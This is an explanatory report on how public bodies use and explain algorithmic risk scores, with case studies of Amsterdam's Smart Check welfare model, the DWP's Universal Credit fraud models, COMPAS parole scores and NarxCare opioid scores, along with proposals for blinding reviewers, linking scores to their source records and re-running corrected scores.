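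Few organisations are likely to ask a supplier for such a feature when they are buying a tool for speed. The Home Office says that IPIC frees staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record", and hospitals measure the benefit of triage software in minutes. Reading reasons takes time, and the fraud analysts spent an extra 16 seconds per payment when they had TreeSHAP. A buyer who measures only speed will probably see an explanation as a delay.

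### Whether a place in a queue is a decision

Organisations have another reason not to explain how a tool sorts cases, because legal duties to explain usually apply to decisions and many organisations do not regard sorting as a decision. European judges have already taken a broader view, holding that a credit score can count as a decision when lenders rely on it heavily, and British guidance on automated decisions is moving in a similar direction.

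The British test in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* resembles the EU's and covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In 2026 the ICO put out for consultation new draft guidance that, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, would define "decision" broadly to include any "conclusion or outcome" of a certain kind. ICO's *What is ADM* gives the example of a system that predicts patients' risk levels and uses them to triage patients. The ICO considers this automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved.

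An organisation's label for its tool does not settle whether the tool makes decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment software as supporting decisions when it was often making them in practice.

Meaningful involvement is also easier to show for cases at the top of a list than for those at the bottom. An IPIC caseworker may consider every recommendation carefully, but nobody considers the cases that a rule excluded or that the team never had time to reach. In arguing for secrecy, the Home Office told the ICO that people who knew the criteria could make their case "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If a low place can keep someone from being removed, a person with a good claim to stay could presumably wait years for the same reason. The Home Office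 can consistently say that IPIC determines when officials act and not whether the action is right, but it can't easily also say that the timing has no significant effect.

The Home Office checks its data and rules once a year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. If it also had caseworkers review a random sample of cases that IPIC had not recommended, it could learn what the tool was missing.

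The EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply in Britain, contains an exemption that suits many sorting tools. Under Article 6(3), a system used in a high-risk field such as migration is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One way to qualify is to perform only a "preparatory task" for a human assessment, and the Act's examples include indexing, searching and translating documents. A developer that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies. Exempt systems are also not subject to the right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems.

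The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. A tool that sorts applications by arrival date would probably qualify as preparatory, but one that sorts applicants by how likely they are to overstay would not, even if a caseworker read every file. The Act also classes software that triages emergency patients or decides which emergency calls get help first as high-risk, so its drafters did not think sorting was always harmless. However, the Act may not cover a tool like IPIC at all, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, even though such rules can move someone down a queue just as far as learned ones.

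New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, makes the same argument as the Home Office. According to the American news site Defector, the agency says its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. The agency receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and now has six algorithms. The first, from 2018, uses 279 inputs, including the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent was abused as a child, to score the risk that a child will suffer severe harm. Its developers based it on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child came to severe harm.

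The agency reasonably argues that it can't review every case equally closely and that random selection would probably miss more children in danger. But a closer review is a significant event for a family, even if it ends with no further action. Past involvement with the agency, including investigations that found no abuse, also raises a family's score. If a high score leads to another investigation, that investigation can help put the same family near the top next time, as refusals did for nationalities in the visa tool. The agency's own audit also found substantial differences between racial and ethnic groups, which it attributed partly to bias. Staff who saw only that a case was a priority couldn't tell whether the neighbourhood or a new injury had made it one.

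### The best defence of giving no reason

Leaving the sorting unexplained may protect the reviewer's independence, which is a better argument for it than the claim that sorting decides nothing. A reviewer who knows why the software picked a case may look for evidence that the software was right, while one who knows only that the case is next has to form an opinion from the file. Protecting independence is also one argument for not letting radiology software mark the image. The experiments on fraud analysts and clinicians offer some support for this, since explanations seldom helped people recognise bad advice and sometimes made them slower or more confident.

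The defence that a tool only sorts the work is strongest when reviewers reach every case before the delay does any harm, a case's place in the queue has no other consequences, and reviewers can't guess the software's assessment from that place. Radiology software comes closest to meeting these conditions. A radiologist reads every scan, and a high place on the list adds no paperwork, whichever diagnosis the radiologist makes. But the radiologist usually knows that the software has flagged a possible bleed, so the reading is not fully independent. Some patients with unflagged bleeds will also wait longer, which a limit on waiting times can reduce but not eliminate.

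The visa tool failed on nearly every count. Caseworkers saw the colour rating, knew that red meant trouble, and had to do extra work to approve a red application. Hiding the reason for the rating did not protect their independence, because they still knew the rating but could not judge whether it was well founded. The EMRT's harm score directly affects the person, so the defence that a tool only sorts the work hardly applies to it. IPIC is in between, because caseworkers see a recommended action and not just a name, and some cases may never reach them.

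An organisation could test whether its tool only sorts the work by hiding the colours, queue positions and recommendations for a random sample of its reviewers' cases, excluding emergencies. It would then compare these cases with visible ones that the tool had rated the same. If staff approved hidden red applications as often as visible ones, the colour was only allocating their time. If they approved the hidden ones more often, the colour was also changing their decisions, and the organisation could no longer justify leaving it unexplained by saying that it only sorted the work.

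## Benefit-fraud checks: investigators told why, and investigators kept blind

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, hides its fraud model's ratings from caseworkers in every case. Amsterdam tried a welfare model, Smart Check, that was designed to show staff which data had led to a flag. Staff at the Dutch tax authority knew that an application for childcare benefit had scored highly, but not why.

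### Amsterdam: a model built to be read

Most people who apply for welfare in Amsterdam deal only with the city's income department. If an application looks doubtful, an employee can pass it to an enforcement investigator, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built the model Smart Check to choose which applications to pass on. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by journalists who obtained the model's code and test results.

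The model used 15 inputs. They covered the applicant's address and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. The designers left out gender and ethnic background, but knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them. Any application that scored above 0.56 got the label "worth investigating".

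Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate part for each input, much as a credit scorecard does. In a plain weighted sum, each extra address would always add the same amount. In this type of model each part can be a curve, so a second address in a year might add almost nothing and a third might add a lot. The software starts with flat curves and takes the inputs in turn, adjusting each curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors on past cases. It repeats this many times. Leaving aside optional parts for pairs of inputs, the finished model has the form

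log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where p is the score, b is a starting value and each f is the curve for one input. In this invented case, the other inputs add nothing:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Three addresses in a year | +0.50 |
| Earlier benefit ended four months ago | +0.20 |
| Savings of €2,000 | −0.30 |
| Total | +0.50 |

A total of 0.50 converts to a score of 0.62, which is above the cut-off. If the investigator finds that two of the addresses belong to somebody else, and that part of the total drops to zero, the score falls to 0.50 and the case is no longer flagged. The points need no attribution method, but they still have a baseline. The software normally centres each curve to average zero over the training cases, so the points compare the applicant with the past cases the city used for training.

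According to the register, the tool showed which data had led to a label, and the city trained staff to use this information without trusting it too much. One investigator checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. The entry does not describe the screen, so it is unclear whether investigators saw points for each input or only the inputs' names.

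### Why a readable model selected badly

The training cases didn't represent new applications well. They came from past investigations, and more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. This difference mainly affects the starting value. If 7% of real applications needed investigating, a matching starting value would be about −2.6. The invented applicant would then have the same drivers with the same points, but would score 0.10 instead of 0.62. A list of drivers doesn't normally include the starting value, so it would look equally convincing beside either score.

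The city also admitted that the labels were subjective. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
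| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last suggests the reverse. The city judged the model by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By the same measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged.

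To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. Among applicants who had needed investigating, the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among those who had not. Most of the gap disappeared when the city tested the new version on the earlier applications.

The city then used the new version on all incoming applications for about three months in mid-2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city carried out more investigations, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 it announced it was shelving the project. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

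The readable design made the model easier to audit, but an investigator looking at one file could not see this bias. "Three addresses in a year" may be a sensible reason to look at one applicant, but may still lead to more wrong flags for one nationality when applied to thousands. The city found the bias by counting the mistakes for each group.

### The Dutch childcare model: a high score without a reason

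The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check by hand. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" was one of the model's inputs. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the officials who checked the flagged applications received no information about why the score was high.

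They were therefore neither independent nor informed. A high score led them to expect something wrong, as a red rating did in the British visa tool, but gave them no particular fact to check. An official in this position has to search the whole file for faults, and can't tell the parent what to prove. A search prompted by a meaningless score could easily turn up a small error, such as a missing signature. This was especially dangerous because the tax authority for years took an "all or nothing" approach, under which such an error could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

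Amnesty's finding covers what officials received, not how they handled each file, so the link between the missing reasons and the false accusations is partly inference. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, but many came under suspicion in another way, when investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The harsh repayment rules would have done great damage even if officials had known the reasons.

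Showing the drivers might have exposed the citizenship input, since an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" listed as a reason for suspicion could have objected. But an official who shared the prejudice might have taken it as confirmation. Removing the input was a more reliable remedy, and it only required someone with authority to look at the model.

### The British model: no score and no reason

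People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't wait for their first payment. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests, and it holds back the riskiest until a caseworker has reviewed them. According to the DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the caseworker isn't shown the score or told that the model made the referral. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives the same account, based on the DWP's own documents. Other fraud checks also refer requests, so it is harder for caseworkers to guess which ones came from the model.

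Foxglove, the legal non-profit that challenged the visa tool, spent three years investigating a DWP fraud algorithm on behalf of disabled claimants. In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove accepts that caseworkers do not see the score and concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of their reviews. But hiding the score protects only the caseworker's decision, because the model still selects who faces a review. A person it refers has to find extra evidence and typically waits a day longer for the money.

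In Targeted Case Reviews, agents re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office says rules drawn from data analysis select most of these claims and the DWP picks some at random. The public record doesn't establish whether agents learn which rule selected a claim. When the DWP released a data protection assessment of the reviews, it blacked out the section on automation, according to *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, a thread on the welfare-rights forum rightsnet. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to select claims and would keep some of its criteria confidential.

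A minister told MPs in October 2026 that the DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the use of both models only if reviewing an advance or an existing claim doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

### What blinding protects

People tend to find what they have been led to expect. In a small experiment from 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five changed their conclusions. A caseworker who sees "high fraud risk" could be swayed in the same way.

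Blinding also allows a fair measure of the model's accuracy. Suppose a worthless model labels 1,000 requests high-risk and 1,000 low-risk, and 10% of each group are fraudulent. If caseworkers see the labels and refuse 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, high-risk requests will appear three times as likely to be fraudulent. Blind caseworkers would refuse about 10% of each group, showing that the labels don't predict fraud. The DWP also uses caseworkers' decisions to improve the model, so without blinding the model could learn from refusals that its own scores had caused.

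For this reason the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP's fairness assessment, reports that caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in high-risk requests as in a comparison sample. The department says this sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It probably drew the same fraction of each group or adjusted the results afterwards, because if half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed two. The ratio also doesn't show how often a flag is right, since 29% against 10% gives the same ratio as 2.9% against 1%.

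The same blind decisions showed where the model went wrong. The figures below compare each group with a reference group set to 1.

| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

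The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those in the reference group, but caseworkers were much less likely to refuse them. If caseworkers had seen the scores, they might have refused more of these older claimants, which would have hidden the problem. The result for non-UK nationals depends on the measure, as in Amsterdam. The model referred them more than twice as often, but a referral was about equally likely to end in refusal. The DWP treated both results as a reason to retrain the model.

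These figures are an imperfect test. The DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, but some of the people refused might be honest claimants who could not produce a document in time. Caseworkers can also see a claimant's age and nationality in the file, so their own prejudices may affect whom they refuse.

### What blinding costs

A reviewer who doesn't know why a claim is on the list has to check everything. Between September 2024 and March 2025, a contractor carried out nearly 155,000 Targeted Case Reviews for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. About four in five reviews in 2024–25 found nothing wrong. The DWP is developing separate models for undeclared self-employment earnings, savings and partners. A reviewer who knew that a claim came from the savings model could start with the bank statements, but might then miss an undeclared partner.

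Blind reviewers also can't report a faulty input. Suppose the model gives a high score to any address that appears on many claims, and forty people apply from the same homeless hostel. A caseworker reviews each file and correctly approves the payment, but each resident waits an extra day, and so will the next one who applies. A caseworker who saw "address shared with 39 other claims" would recognise the hostel and could report the fault, as Allegheny's screeners might have done with their miscalculated scores.

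Group statistics can partly replace this. The DWP found the problem with older claimants without showing anyone the drivers, but its table doesn't identify the input responsible. The same is true of the higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, which apparently doesn't come from nationality itself. The IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain, looked at classified material and was assured that the model uses neither nationality nor anything similar as a risk factor (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Some other input, or a combination, must therefore differ between the groups. National statistics also wouldn't reveal a problem confined to one hostel with forty residents.

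The DWP could keep most of the benefits of blinding by revealing the drivers after the caseworker has recorded a decision. The decision would remain independent, and the caseworker could still report that an input was wrong or made no sense. This would take extra time, so the department might do it only for a sample of approved requests, where a faulty input is most likely to have caused the flag. The drivers would come too late to shorten the caseworker's search, and staff who saw the drivers for many cases would gradually learn which factors lead to a flag.

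### Whether claimants would game what staff can see

The DWP, like the Home Office with IPIC, gives the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy. In its transparency record, the department withholds the model's design, its training data and even the number of requests it scores. The National Audit Office's 2025 report says the department also withheld its early 2024 fairness results because publishing them would weaken the model. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that the chair of the Public Accounts Committee disputed that such data would help fraudsters. The department evidently came to see less danger in publishing fairness results, since it released the following year's in July 2025. Knowing that the model over-refers people in their late fifties does not tell a fraudster which answer to change.

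A list of drivers would reveal more about how the score works, and information given to staff can leak. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who qualified for social programmes. Around the time the government released the formula to local officials, an unusual number of households began to score just low enough to qualify. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

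The Colombian officials had the whole formula and influence over the interviews that fed it. A DWP caseworker who saw three drivers of one request would know much less. The caseworker would also have less to gain than an Allegheny screener who adjusted entries to get a fairer score. But thousands of people do the DWP's reviews, many of them employed by a contractor, and a criminal group would need help from only one or two. Caseworkers can also accidentally reveal a driver, for instance by asking every flagged person for a tenancy agreement.

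How much a leak matters depends on whether people can fake the input. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which the organisation announces a rule and each person then alters their data if the gain exceeds the cost. If a successful advance is worth £600, it is worth paying £100 to arrange a false address but not £1,000 for a false employment history.

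The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that the DWP relies on claimants to give accurate information and report changes. Claimants can most easily hide self-employment earnings, savings and partners, which the department's three models in development are meant to uncover. Unless they use a false identity, they have far less control over the DWP's own record of the other benefits it pays them, so showing staff a driver based on that record carries little risk. Amsterdam's inputs were similarly mixed, since the city could check earlier benefits in its own files but depended more on applicants for information about assets.

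An organisation can respond to gaming by making its rule stricter, but *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that honest people then have to do more to pass. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that an organisation can make more mistakes by hiding its rule than by publishing it, because people have to guess the rule from what happened to others and can guess wrongly. Both papers use simplified mathematical models, so they show what can happen, not how benefit claimants behave.

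The DWP's secrecy is also weaker than it looks, because a refused claimant can ask for another advance. An honest claimant makes one request and learns nothing about the model, but a criminal group with many false identities could vary one answer at a time and see which requests went through the same day. It could learn a good deal this way without help from any caseworker.

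## Parole and prescription scores: tracing a wrong data point to its source

A British benefits caseworker sees neither the fraud model's score nor its drivers. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, could see both the score that counted against him at his parole hearing and the answers used to calculate it. He found a wrong answer, but the company that sold the software would not reveal how much that answer had raised his score. NarxCare, which scores American patients' use of opioids and other controlled drugs, shows their scores and prescriptions on one screen. Doctors still turned away a patient whose scores were apparently based partly on her dogs' medicine.

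### A wrong answer on question 19

Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. By July 2016 he had served about 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board still refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who worked with New York's Legal Aid Society, tells his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

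New York's version of COMPAS used two inputs to assess behaviour in prison, the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see the answer, and his record showed that it was wrong. But Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights and the rest of the formula as trade secrets, and the parole board didn't know them either, so no one at the prison could tell whether the mistake had affected his score.

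Rodríguez got round this by asking other prisoners to show him their reports. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another man, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

This was good evidence that question 19 mattered, but it came from someone else's score. A scale like this ranks people against a comparison group, so the same change in the underlying total could move one man seven places and another only two. Rodríguez also noticed that some men with violent incidents in the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no", so an evaluator's opinion could apparently outweigh the official record.

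In September 2016 a prison coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before the next hearing, but nobody produced a new assessment. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, but he still had the same high score when he went before the board in January 2017. He told the commissioners that it did not represent him, and this time they released him despite the score. By then he had spent another six months in prison. Nobody can say whether the board would have released him at the first hearing if the score had been correct.

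New York's parole board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in an opinion article announced in Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

### What the Wisconsin court accepted

Judges in Wisconsin had already considered whether a court may use a secret score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ruled out probation, partly because COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe weighed the inputs.

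In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The court noted that his report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of times he had been arrested (12). He could check those answers and argue that the score was wrong, even though he couldn't see the calculation. Rodríguez did the same with his own report, but it wasn't enough because the report couldn't show him that the wrong answer he found had affected his score.

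Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, it also remained unclear how the tool used sex. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed both sexes in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The judges accepted the use of sex either way, because they believed it made the scores more accurate. Loomis's expert witness said that the trial judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

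The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies question its treatment of minorities. These warnings may make a judge more cautious about every score, but they don't help anyone find a score that contains a mistake. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

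### NarxCare: scores above the prescriptions

American states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss), turns these records into scores for prescribers and pharmacists to use. More than 20 states use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*.

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes a screen of tiles, which each state can configure. Three "Narx Scores", from 000 to 999, summarise the patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. An Overdose Risk Score compares the patient's prescription history with the histories of people who died of an accidental overdose. In a product sheet, Bamboo Health (2023) also advertises a list of "Key Contributing Factors" for this score. A graph shows each prescription as a coloured bar, and a table lists them all.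 Users can click a bar for details or hover over a prescriber's name to see the address.

The company publishes the arithmetic for the Narx Scores. For each input, the software ranks the patient from 0 to 99 against other people in the state's database. It does this for four periods, from the past 60 days to the past two years, and averages the four ranks. It then takes a weighted average across the inputs. The last digit of the score is the number of active prescriptions. The table shows the company's example, followed by an invented version in which some of the prescriptions were for a dog.

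| Input | Weight | Average rank | Points | Rank without the dog | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1 | 77 | 9.6 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 61 | 7.6 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Opioid dose | 3 | 84 | 31.5 | 40 | 15.0 |
| Sedative dose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 2 | 57 | 14.3 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Total | 8 | | 63 | | 36 |

The patient has two active prescriptions, so the score is 632. If one of those was the dog's, it should be 361.

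The points alone would show a pharmacist that the opioid dose mattered most, but not that some of the drugs went to a dog. The pharmacist might spot the vet's name in the prescriptions, but without the points couldn't tell whether leaving out the dog's drugs would lower the score by 5 or by 271.

Two of the company's own examples show how misleading a driver can be without the records behind it. In one, a man with back pain has seen 17 prescribers in a year. He may be going from doctor to doctor to collect drugs, or the prescribers may all work at the same clinic, which their addresses would show. In the other, a woman has a narcotic score although no pharmacy has dispensed her an opioid. The software gives people on sedatives a narcotic score to remind doctors that combining sedatives with opioids is dangerous. A pharmacist who looked for her opioid prescription would find nothing, and might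 reasonably suspect a missing record.

### Prescriptions for two dogs

In July 2020, a 32-year-old student named Kathryn went to a hospital in Michigan with severe pain from endometriosis. On her fourth day there, a staff member told her that some scores in her chart were very high and she would get no more opioids. The hospital sent her home still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report, according to WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021).

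Kathryn eventually came across a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids, sedatives and barbiturates for her two dogs, and prescriptions for animals go under the owner's name. Her record may have looked like that of someone getting large doses from several doctors. It is unknown how much the dogs' prescriptions added to her scores. She took both an opioid and a sedative herself, which is a recognised risk for overdose, and the company said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score.

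The dogs' prescriptions were real, and a state has good reason to record them, since an owner could take the drugs. The mistake was to count them as Kathryn's. Some states require a paw print or another animal icon beside such prescriptions, but WIRED reports that the prescriptions can apparently still affect the owner's scores. A pharmacist also can't tell from the icon what the score would be without them.

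Ryan Ward, a patient in Florida, took buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction that is itself an opioid and can raise a patient's scores. Six pharmacies refused to fill his prescription. At another, Ward explained his situation first. The pharmacist saw a very high overdose score but realised that it made no sense to refuse someone a drug that prevents overdoses, and filled the prescription.

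Patients can't check NarxCare for themselves. Bamboo Health tells them to request their prescription data from the state and to ask the state to correct any errors. Like Rodríguez, they can see their records but not how much each one contributed to the score. Some states don't allow corrections, according to WIRED, and Kathryn was still trying to clear her record a year later.

### How well the overdose score works

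Correcting an input makes a score more accurate only if the model predicts something. The Overdose Risk Score had a precision of 75% in Bamboo Health's original data, but that figure can't apply to ordinary patients. Precision here is the share of flagged people who had died of an overdose. By the company's other figures, the score caught 57% of the people who died and wrongly flagged 19% of those who didn't, which gives a precision of 75% only if the two groups are the same size, since 57 / (57 + 19) = 0.75. In the data, the living outnumbered the dead by about 100 to 1, so the precision would be 57 / (57 + 1,900), or about 3%.

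The company's table of scores leads to a similar conclusion. Only about 11% of the people who scored 600 or more had died, while more than half of those who died had scored below 300.

The results were worse in a second state, where the score flagged 63% of the people who had died and 59% of those who hadn't, which is hardly better than choosing at random. Bamboo Health notes that this test included only about 400 deaths, and that many overdoses now involve illegal opioids, which the state databases don't record. The company also now says that the score doesn't predict overdoses, though its 2023 guide called it an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death".

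Independent researchers have had trouble reproducing the published performance. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model from the company's description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions had a precision between 0.01 and 0.32. They suggest that undisclosed inputs or processing steps may explain the gap, but the equal-sized groups probably explain much of it. The rebuilt models also predicted different outcomes from the original, such as starting treatment for addiction.

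The narcotic score has performed somewhat better. *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Clinical Opioid* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. A CTN Library summary describes the score's accuracy at detecting risky opioid use as fair and suggests that pharmacies could use it for screening.

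None of these studies measured whether patients fare better when their doctors see the scores. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that nobody had measured this for the Overdose Risk Score. They contrast it with STORM, a tool for American veterans whose effect on patients researchers have tested in randomised studies. STORM lists a patient's risk factors beside suggested ways to reduce the risk.

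Regulators have so far not acted against NarxCare. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA to classify it as a medical device and take it off the market, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds that July, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. A patients' group asked for a formal review in spring 2025, according to an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). In February 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that NarxCare still avoided the FDA's review of new devices. They doubt that clinicians can independently review the basis of its scores, as the exemption requires. Bamboo Health responds to such criticism by saying that it gives its clients the inputs and their weights.

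### From each driver to its dated entries

A screen that linked each driver to its source would have made both disputes easier to settle. Clicking "17 prescribers" should open only the prescriptions the software counted, because a patient's full history may include older ones that no longer count. Each entry should show the date, the prescriber's address and whether the prescription was for a person or an animal.

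Question 19 is harder to link to a source because the answer was an opinion. The link could show who ticked the box, when and for what stated reason, alongside the disciplinary file. If the file is empty, the screen should show that and the dates the file covers. A note reading "No infractions since 2006" would have made the conflict with the "yes" easy to see.

The screen also has to distinguish the score's drivers from other facts shown near it. States can add a warning to NarxCare that a patient has survived an overdose. Bamboo Health says on a help page that the Overdose Risk Score does not include this history, but a busy pharmacist who saw the warning beside a high score could easily assume that it did.

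### Keeping the inputs as they were scored

Reviewers can't explain last year's score from a link to today's records. NarxCare gives less weight to prescriptions as they age, so a patient's score can fall even if no one corrects the records. Because the score ranks patients against others in the state, it can also change when the company updates the comparison table. In 2023 some users had access to a second version of the Overdose Risk Score, with different inputs and weights, while others still used the first.

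The software therefore has to save a frozen copy each time a reviewer uses a score. The copy should contain the value of every input, references to the source entries, the comparison table, the model version, the score and the drivers shown on screen. Without the model version, a later investigator can't tell whether a score changed because of the patient or the software. Frozen copies would also help an agency find every family affected by a fault like Allegheny's miscalculated inputs.

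The EU's AI Act requires only part of this. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Negotiators agreed to postpone these duties until December 2027. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the Act doesn't expressly require a copy of every input.

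Six months is also too short for many disputes. If New York had kept the log of Rodríguez's assessment for only that long, it could have deleted the log before his second hearing. Regulation B, the American lending rule, is more useful because it generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and their statement of reasons for 25 months after telling the applicant their decision. Even that is shorter than the five years an applicant has to sue under ECOA. It would be safer to keep the frozen copy until every appeal deadline has passed, and for as long as anyone might still rely on the score.

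### Correcting the record and re-running the score

The prison coordinator agreed that Rodríguez's answer was wrong, but the score stayed the same because nobody ran the assessment again. A correction should trigger a new score automatically, or at least stop staff from using the old one until somebody recalculates it.

The software should first rerun the original model version on the frozen inputs, changing only the wrong value. The difference from the original score shows how much the mistake mattered. The software can then calculate a current score with up-to-date records and the current model. If it calculated only the current score, a patient whose score fell from 632 to 361 couldn't tell whether the cause was the correction, the passage of time or a new version of the model.

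Re-running a score also avoids much of the trade-secret objection. Northpointe could have told Rodríguez what his score would be with a "no" on question 19 without publishing any weights. Someone who could change the answers hundreds of times might work out the formula, but a company could limit re-runs to answers in dispute. If a defendant does need the formula, Wexler suggests disclosing it under a court order that forbids the defence from sharing it. The developer of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, already gives defendants access to its code on those terms.

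The new score also has to reach the people who acted on the old one. Correcting the database would not have led Kathryn's gynaecologist to reconsider. The state controls the prescription data, Bamboo Health calculates the score and the doctor decides on treatment, so each can send the patient to one of the others. If the software logs who views each score, the state could notify everyone who had recently viewed the wrong one.

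### Who may open the records

Showing a reviewer the records behind a score can expose more than the reviewer needs. A list of prescriptions can reveal a psychiatric illness or treatment for addiction, and in some states police can search the prescription databases without a warrant. Rodríguez found out what question 19 did only because other prisoners let him read their reports, and no official system should depend on prisoners sharing their records. In child protection, the entry behind "five earlier reports" might identify a neighbour who made one of them.

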